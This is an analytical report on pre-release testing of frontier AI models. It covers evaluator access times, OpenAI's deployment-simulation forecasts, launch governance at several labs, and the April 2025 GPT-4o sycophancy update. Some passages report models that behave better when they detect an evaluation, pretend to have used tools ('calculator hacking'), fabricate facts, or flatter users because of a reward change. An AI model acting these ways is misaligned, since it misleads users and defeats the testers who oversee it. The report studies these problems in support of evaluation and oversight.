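| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | First checkpoint 12 days before launch; no formal assessment | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Work on two pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |

For models released since June 2026, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June, and Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, both done in partnership with the developers. The list does not include how long METR had access to each model.

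Testers usually have access to a model for longer than they spend testing it. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and saw the model released on 7 August, so it had about three weeks of work in a four-week period. For Opus 4.5, American government testers had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Sources can also count the same period differently. OpenAI's card lists 15 days for METR on o3, while METR's own report lists three weeks, which would agree if OpenAI counted only working days.

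Apollo received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time. It has also indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

Many of these testers worked on a version that the public never used. METR tested earlier checkpoints of both GPT-4.5 and o3, while OpenAI ran a last round of automated tests on the launched GPT-4.5 and on the launch candidates for o3. This division of labour makes sense because only the fast tests can be finished before the model changes again. But repeating a few of the most important slow tests on the final model would show whether the differences between versions affect the results.

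The table's rows measure different things, so they can't show that testing time fell steadily from seven months to three working days. The GPT-4 row records when OpenAI began recruiting, while the Opus 4.6 row records one institute's working days. The table also omits models with no published duration, and their testing windows may have been longer or shorter.

Even for a single tester, the table shows no steady rise or fall in testing time. METR's testing time rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week, Opus 4.5 for eight days and Opus 4.6 for three working days. Three working days is worryingly short, but three reviews are too few to establish a trend.

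### The 20-day standard

The EU Code of Practice calls for enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, describes at least 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems", according to miclchen's quotation.

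UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the 20-working-day standard. METR had a week with GPT-4.5, or about 25%. GPT-5 is the only recent model in the table that meets the standard, and only if METR kept its access for the full four weeks until release day, which the public record doesn't show clearly. Four weeks is exactly 20 working days, and METR spent about three-quarters of them testing.

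Neither document sets 20 days as a fixed minimum for every release. Charnock and colleagues write that the Code requires this period for most evaluations, but the Code introduces it with "for example". The Code also lets developers skip outside evaluation of a model that is similar to, and no riskier than, one they have already assessed. AEF-1's wording covers only substantially new systems.

Some models need less testing time. METR could compare GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with GPT-5, which it had tested three months earlier, and judged the newer model a low-risk, incremental improvement. But its estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, was still imprecise, ranging from 75 minutes to almost six hours. In making its judgement, METR also assumed that OpenAI had made no risky changes to the model's design or training incentives, which outsiders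 can know only if the developer tells them.

Apollo evidently thought Opus 4.6 needed more than a short review, although it followed Opus 4.5 by only ten weeks. If an experienced tester needs new experiments before it can assess a model, the developer should not treat the model as a minor update, whatever its version number.

A longer testing window requires the developer to keep staff available to help the testers, and may delay the release. The model may also change so much during the 20 days that the testers' version no longer represents the final one well.

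The standard also fits badly with current release schedules. Anthropic's releases in the summer of 2026 came 21, 24 and 39 days apart. With 28 calendar days for each review, testers would have had to start on the next model before finishing the last one in two of three cases. A developer that wants to keep that pace and meet the standard has to give outsiders checkpoints earlier in development, or save the full 20 days for models that are substantially new. Doing both seems most realistic.

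### Complaints about time and money

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced its safety testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had only days to test o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved said the testing was less thorough and had too few resources. Sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

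According to the report, OpenAI had committed to giving models extra training on specialised data to find out how dangerous they could become, but had done so only with older, less capable ones. The company also tested checkpoints that it then developed further, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The company said no standard required the extra training, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

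Automation resolves only part of the criticism, because it helps much less with the slower tests. The comparison with GPT-4 is also weaker than it sounds, because its baseline is a single, unusually long review. METR had only 15 days to test o3, but that was twice as long as it had for GPT-4.5 two months earlier.

By July 2026, testers were complaining to Axios about limited access to models as well as limited time. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps the number of requests. They soon reach the cap and can't run large tests in the time they have. Twenty days on such a connection might produce fewer results than one week without limits. The Code calls for enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, so a tester negotiating access should ask for a number of runs as well as a number of days.

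Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer wanted a tougher cybersecurity benchmark that required models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One leading AI company dismissed this and said its model could look for flaws on the open internet. That would risk repeating the Hugging Face breach of the week before.

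Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said these problems all arise because developers give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies provide it with access and with tokens, the units in which developers meter use of a model. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because METR had seen sensitive information.

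Testers have still spoken up despite that dependence, though they can complain about a short window far more easily than they can get a longer one. METR wrote in its report on o3 that the work took "only three weeks", and Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6.

### The same review in 28 days and in 7

Suppose a developer offers an outside team access to a new model for 28 days, or 20 working days. The table shows one way the team could use that time, and what it could do in a single week. The schedule is illustrative, but its durations are in line with those given above.

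| Task | 28 days (20 working days) | 7 days (5 working days) |
|---|---|---|
| Check the connection and repeat some tests on an older model | Days 1–2 | Day 1 |
| Run automated benchmarks | Days 2–4 | Days 1–2 |
| Expert red-teaming | Days 3–12 | Days 2–4 |
| First round of agent tasks | Days 4–8 | Days 2–4, with shorter runs |
| Read the records, repair the tools and run again | Days 9–14 | A few records on day 4 |
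| Build a new test for a surprising result | Days 11–16 | No time |
| Repeat the main tests on the release candidate | Days 17–18 | Benchmarks only, on day 5 |
| Write up and discuss the findings | Days 19–20 | Day 5 |
| Trial with human participants | Use an earlier trial | Use an earlier trial |

The shorter review still includes nearly every kind of test, so its summary might look much like the longer one's. But the team loses most of its chance to react to what it finds.

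If the benchmarks show a large jump in virology scores on the second day of a four-week review, the biologists have time to find out whether the model has learned something useful or just become better at multiple-choice questions, and to write a new test if the existing ones are inconclusive. In a one-week review, they have only two more days to question the model before reporting that the score rose for reasons they could not establish.

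If a faulty tool stops half the agent runs before they finish, a team on the longer schedule has almost a week to notice, repair the tool and start again. A team on the shorter schedule may not read enough records to notice, and would then count those runs as evidence that the model can't do the task.

Preparation can recover some of the lost time. A team can build its tests and debug them on older models before the testing period starts. It can also let the developer run the benchmarks and then check a sample of the results. METR called this promising after OpenAI shared some internal results for GPT-4.5. Charnock and colleagues suggest deeper technical access as another partial remedy. If testers can see the probabilities behind a model's answers, they need fewer runs to get a reliable result. Extra documents help less, because a team with five days has no time to read them.

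With only a week, the team should also cover fewer risks. It would do better to study one or two that could change the release decision than to test all of them briefly, and it should list the rest as untested. Even then, the developer will receive the findings on a Friday, and if it plans to release the model the following Monday, it will have only a weekend to fix any problems.

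## Predicting behaviour in ordinary use

A developer can test a new model for four weeks and still not know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Red-teamers deliberately search for failures, so the number they find depends partly on their skill.

OpenAI has tried to forecast this figure by replaying real conversations using a model it has not yet released, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that across four releases in the GPT-5 series, the method was much better than OpenAI's existing tests at predicting which faults would become more or less common. But its forecasts of the rates were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

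### Why hard prompts make poor forecasts

OpenAI builds benchmarks called Challenging Prompts from conversations that earlier models handled badly, which is a sensible way to check whether a fix has worked. When OpenAI improved a long-running agent's results on tests built from real incidents, the agent also behaved more safely in use.

A developer can't use a fixed ratio to convert the failure rate on these prompts into a rate for real use, because the ratio varies between models and types of fault. GPT-5.1 produced harassing content in response to 29.4% of the relevant Challenging Prompts, but in only about 70 of every 100,000 replies in ChatGPT, which is roughly 400 times less often. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The prompts are based on the failures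 of older models, and a new model may fail in different situations.

Hard prompts also cover too little. None of the four models failed on the extremism prompts, so the results did not separate them. In ChatGPT, however, the rate of extremist content was 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5, 2.0 and then 0.8 with the next two models, and 4.6 with GPT-5.4. These rates are low, but the last is almost six times the one before it.

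Reviewers cannot write a prompt to test for a fault that nobody has imagined. GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI named this "calculator hacking" only after the model was in use.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can also distort the results. In one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this kind of result as part of a broader decline in people's ability to oversee AI agents. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese models, can also tell when someone is evaluating them, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

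A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on it, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how far the test results were wrong. In Anthropic's audits, a judge connected signs of test awareness in the model's internal workings to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

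Some experiments suggest that models look safer than they are when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. According to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, misaligned behaviour rose moderately when Anthropic suppressed one of a Claude model's internal signals for recognising tests.

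OpenAI found an error in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results considerably, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed them in opposite directions.

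These findings may be compatible, because the line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured. A model that correctly guesses a test's purpose can give the answer the testers hope for, but one that guesses wrongly may fail even though it would have behaved well in ordinary use. A reviewer can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed safety margin, because the error may go in either direction. A test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work would be better.

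### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation borrows its prompts from real users. Call the model now in service Y and the unreleased candidate X.

1. **Sample.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and removes the rest. The part it keeps is called a prefix.
2. **Regenerate.** X writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
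3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking.
4. **Freeze and predict.** The developer adds any important new faults to its list and fixes the instructions by which a grader will recognise each one. For a fault c, the share of simulated replies that contain it is the predicted rate, r_c(X→Y).
5. **Check.** If the developer launches X, it runs the same grader on real conversations with X. The share of these replies that contain the fault is the realised rate, r_c(X).

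The arrow points from the model that writes the replies to the model whose conversations supply the prefixes. So r_c(5.4→5.2) is the predicted rate for GPT-5.4, based on what people asked GPT-5.2.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for a train time, got an answer, and then asked about the return journey. The simulation keeps the conversation through that second question and has GPT-5.4 answer it. If GPT-5.4 pretends to have looked up a timetable, the grader counts one case of lying about tools.

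The grader is also a language model. Because its instructions stay fixed, OpenAI can't redefine a fault after seeing the result. But if the grader can't recognise some kind of deception, that deception will be missing from both the forecast and the check, which may still agree perfectly. For misaligned behaviour such as inventing facts, the grader also reads the candidate's written reasoning. This works only while the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and AISI's findings suggest that the reasoning may become less reliable.

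Replayed conversations seem to solve much of the problem of evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. For every type of conventional test, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

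The team also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. These results are for GPT-5.2, and a more suspicious model might detect more signs of a test.

### What the forecasts got right

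Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of misalignment, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

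Whether a fault will become more or less common is the easiest thing to forecast. The team focused on faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where the two methods could be compared, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and Challenging Prompts in 54%. Across all tracked categories, deployment simulation was correct 84% of the time.

The 92% for simulation and 54% for Challenging Prompts are 12 and 7 out of only 13 cases. In three of those cases, Challenging Prompts missed because the extremism test returned zero for both the old and the new model. Without them, the scores would be nine and seven out of ten, a much smaller gap. Those cases should still count, because a test that never finds anything has a weakness. When the smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

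Simulation can also predict how often a fault will occur. Across 60 forecasts (20 faults for each of three models), the correlation between predicted and realised rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. On this scale, predicting 2 per 100,000 when the true rate is 1 is as large an error as predicting 200 when it is 100. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

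The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are hundreds of times more common than others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

### What the forecasts got wrong

The simulation failed its hardest test, the comparison with the previous model's rates. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome, so a lower score is better. If a fault appeared in K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the score was −(K log p + (N−K) log(1−p))/N. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

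A few categories explain most of that result. The table gives the number of cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
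| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row gives the strongest support for the method. Lying about tools became more than three times as common, and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate. A reviewer who assumed no change would have missed the increase. But the simulation also predicted that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts about half as often as GPT-5.2, and it did so more often. That one error was enough to make the simulation less accurate on average than assuming no change.

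The forecast for calculator hacking was the least accurate. It was too low by a factor of 21, even though OpenAI already knew about the fault and was looking for it. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Simulation did better than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. The advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the team doesn't treat the result as confirmation because it had corrected mistakes in its analysis after seeing the outcomes.

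OpenAI filed only its first set of forecasts, on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Filing before looking protects against adjusting the forecasts to fit the outcomes, but a launch committee would have had only the March set, which did not significantly beat either alternative.

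There is limited but encouraging evidence that the method can also find new faults. The team says its automated audit would have found calculator hacking before the launch of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period, so the evidence comes from a single, fairly common fault.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by having it answer prefixes from its own users:

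r_c(5.4→5.2) / r_c(5.4) = [r_c(5.4→5.2) / r_c(5.4→5.4)] × [r_c(5.4→5.4) / r_c(5.4)]

The left side is the full error. In the first bracket, only the source of the conversations changes, so it measures the effect of using old prefixes. The second compares GPT-5.4's simulated replies with its real ones, so it measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces the product. If one error pushes the forecast too high and the other pushes it too low, they partly cancel, and the forecast looks more reliable than it is.

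Most of the large errors came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live service. The team has since fixed this, and software is easier to repair than a forecast of what the public will want. It has yet to show that the repaired version works on a new release.

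A reviewer can run part of this check ahead of a launch. Before forecasting the new model X, the developer can have Y, the model already in service, answer its own users' prefixes and compare the results with Y's real rates. If the simulation can't reproduce those rates, its forecast for X deserves little trust.

Old conversations can still make predictions less accurate. For the typical fault, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may have come from OpenAI changing the models' standing instructions during that time. The team had sampled conversations from a long period and later concluded that using the most recent ones might have been better.

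Fast releases leave developers little time to learn from mistaken forecasts. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's real behaviour from 7 to 21 days after launch, and then had to analyse the results. The conversations sampled from GPT-5.2 begin only 29 days after those from GPT-5.1. On that schedule, a developer would barely have finished checking one forecast before it needed the next.

### Simulating an agent's tools

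Replaying a chat is fairly simple because the model only has to write a reply. Replaying an agent's task is harder because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other services, and each step depends on what the last one returned. The files may also have changed since the original conversation. If the developer connects an untested model to the real systems, the model could leak data or break something during the test.

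OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex. They gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. It could also run some commands on the copied code and return the actual output.

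To test how realistic the simulations were, researchers showed a third model one real continuation and one simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when the simulation had all of them. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

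The result is promising, though the test conditions were somewhat favourable. The imitator and the judge were both GPT-5.4, and the team tuned their instructions over eight rounds. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and only from cases where OpenAI had the complete code. A newer agent may also take a very different route from the old one, which would make the record of the original conversation less useful.

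Even so, a developer can use the method to identify likely problems before its own staff start to rely on a model. OpenAI used it to forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories during internal use. OpenAI also reported a replay of Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which applies the same idea in a release review.

### What outsiders can do with public data

External evaluators usually can't see a developer's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their chats published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each generated new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

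Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. This is weak evidence about any single fault, but surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error in forecasts of misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. An evaluator with one week of access could therefore produce a rough forecast without asking the developer for user data. However, the chats originally came from OpenAI's models, so they may be a poorer guide to another company's users, and nobody has shown that they help with agents.

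### How many conversations a forecast needs

A simulation can only count faults that turn up in its sample. Suppose a fault occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies. The chance that n independent replies are all free of it is (1 − 0.00003)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this must fall to 0.05, which happens when n is about 3/0.00003, or 100,000. The numerator is 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

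The same rule gives the sample size for any rare fault as 3 divided by the fault's rate. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, a product that sends 100 million replies a day.

| Rate of the fault | Replies needed for a 95% chance of one case | Cases a day in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 |

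The rule also works in reverse. If 100,000 replies contain no cases of a fault, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.003%. At that rate, the fault could still occur thousands of times a day.

One case is enough to show that a fault exists, but not to estimate how common it is. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times, and they wanted to be 95% sure of catching all of up to ten such faults. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only new faults that occur in more than roughly 0.003% of conversations, a rate at which they would expect to see each fault about 20 times.

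The grader's mistakes matter more as faults get rarer. Suppose a fault occurs in 0.003% of replies and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. A sample of 100,000 replies will then contain about three real cases and ten false alarms, so someone has to read the flagged replies before the count is of much use.

This kind of test is still attractive when a review has little time, because it runs in parallel, like a benchmark, and the developer can reuse its software and graders for the next model.

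### What replay cannot reach

The method is unsuitable for rare catastrophes, even with more computing power. Helping somebody build a weapon is unacceptable even once, but if that failure occurs once in ten million conversations, it has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Developers can learn more from a sample of the same size by choosing riskier conversations more often and giving each one less weight in the final estimate. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth examining. Choosing conversations this way helps only if the old data already contain the dangerous request or something close to it. People who attack a new model will try new methods, and OpenAI's sample left out its Temporary Chats, business customers and anyone who had not allowed the use of their data. Somebody planning a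 crime could easily be in one of those groups. Red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests therefore remain necessary, whatever a simulation predicts.

New kinds of use also make behaviour harder to predict, even when users mean no harm. The prefixes show what people asked of an older model, after they had learned not to bother with some requests. When a better model arrives, they may give it their tax returns or let it run part of a business. A new product has no past conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method works when a model's capabilities change suddenly. A small user trial before launch can reveal some of these new uses, and monitoring live traffic can catch others later.

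Slow effects on people are even harder to predict, because the method looks at a single reply. The earlier turns contain the old model's replies, so the simulation does not show how weeks of using the new model would change what a person asks or believes. The team found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments with several turns, and several turns are still too few to show a habit forming. The forecast for replies that encourage emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, and even a perfect forecast would not have measured how many people had come to depend on the model. A lonely user could gradually stop calling friends without the model ever writing a reply that a grader would flag.

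## Deciding whether to launch

The people deciding whether to launch a model have test results, perhaps a forecast, and some doubts that nobody has had time to settle. Developers have fairly detailed rules for handling such doubts when a model might help someone cause a catastrophe, but their rules for everyday behaviour have been much looser. OpenAI found this out in April 2025, when it launched a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

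### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group advises them first. The group receives a Capabilities Report with the results of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has already set a score that suggests the model may have crossed a danger threshold. If the results are unclear, the group can ask for a slower study, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory work. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and the risk that remains.

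The group can recommend a launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. It can't stop a launch, because it "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" and OpenAI's leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice.

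Good advice also depends on the staff who prepare the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, together approve each risk report and any deployment plans that follow from it. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report only after the two have approved it.

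Anthropic's staff see more than OpenAI's. At least 200 of them receive the full risk report, and everyone with regular clearance receives a lightly redacted one. Staff can report violations anonymously and can take a complaint about the officer to a board member. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound.

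Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, a model at a critical capability level could become generally available only after a corporate governance body accepted a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The framework listed three councils that might review the company's response to a dangerous capability, but did not specify which would make the final decision.

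At OpenAI and Anthropic, the person responsible for the company's commercial success also makes the final decision on safety, alone or with one colleague. Most businesses work this way, and somebody has to be accountable. But advisers who object have little power of their own, so a lot depends on whether the written rules require the company to stop a launch.

### What blocks a launch

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that has reached High capability in a tracked area, such as biology or cybersecurity, can't be launched unless its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses of several hundred billion dollars.

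The framework doesn't set a number or standard of proof for "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted after the 2025 revision, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance. That seems fair, since two honest people could read the same Safeguards Report and reach opposite conclusions, and the chief executive would be free to follow either.

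OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI must add safeguards before it deploys the model. If it accepts the risk, it must record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. Recording those conditions is especially useful because the people who monitor the model after launch then know what to look for.

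OpenAI applied its rules to GPT-6 Astra before it had proof that the model was dangerous. On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of new test results, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

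OpenAI paused about two weeks of the reinforcement learning it needed for deployment, and its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff halt the process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a monitoring alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

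OpenAI eventually judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, but limited access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A committee that can't honestly approve a full launch may still be able to approve a more limited one.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate protections. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but when it announced the update on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, Astra might already have crossed the threshold. People who revise a standard while a valuable product has yet to meet it have an obvious incentive to make it easier to meet. This doesn't show that OpenAI did so, but it is a good reason for someone outside the company to check.

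The blocking decision may also move earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this.

Anthropic's current policy has fewer automatic stops. Each risk report must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks, but a finding of high risk doesn't by itself prevent a launch if the chief executive and the officer think the benefits outweigh the risks.

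### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's rules for severe risks would have been little help with the GPT-4o update. They covered incremental updates mainly when these brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the rules nine days before the rollout began, because the risks of persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o routinely, and had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024. But the April 2025 version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

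OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The table shows the evidence the company had before launch.

| Source of evidence | What it showed | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results | Informed it |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users, with some on suicide and health | OpenAI went ahead to a user trial after its safety checks | Could block the launch |
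| Small trial with real users (an A/B test) | The users seemed to like the new model | Informed it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style | Informed it |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed | None |
| Research on mirroring and emotional reliance | Not yet part of the launch process | None |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had explicitly asked the hands-on testers to check for it. The company therefore had to decide whether to trust good metrics or a vague unease. It launched because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

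The likely cause was a change to the reward. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply by combining several signals, such as whether the reply is correct, safe and helpful. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to favor replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

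For example, suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering reply wins whenever the primary signal has less than two-thirds of the weight.

So two changes that each weaken the primary signal by 20 points could seem harmless separately but cause problems when combined. OpenAI gives a similar account, which it calls an early assessment. It had tested many adjustments individually, found them beneficial, and then combined them. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

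The reward change also made the second encouraging result, the user trial, much weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up, and then used thumbs-up ratings to judge it in the trial, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty could be expected to do well on these measures.

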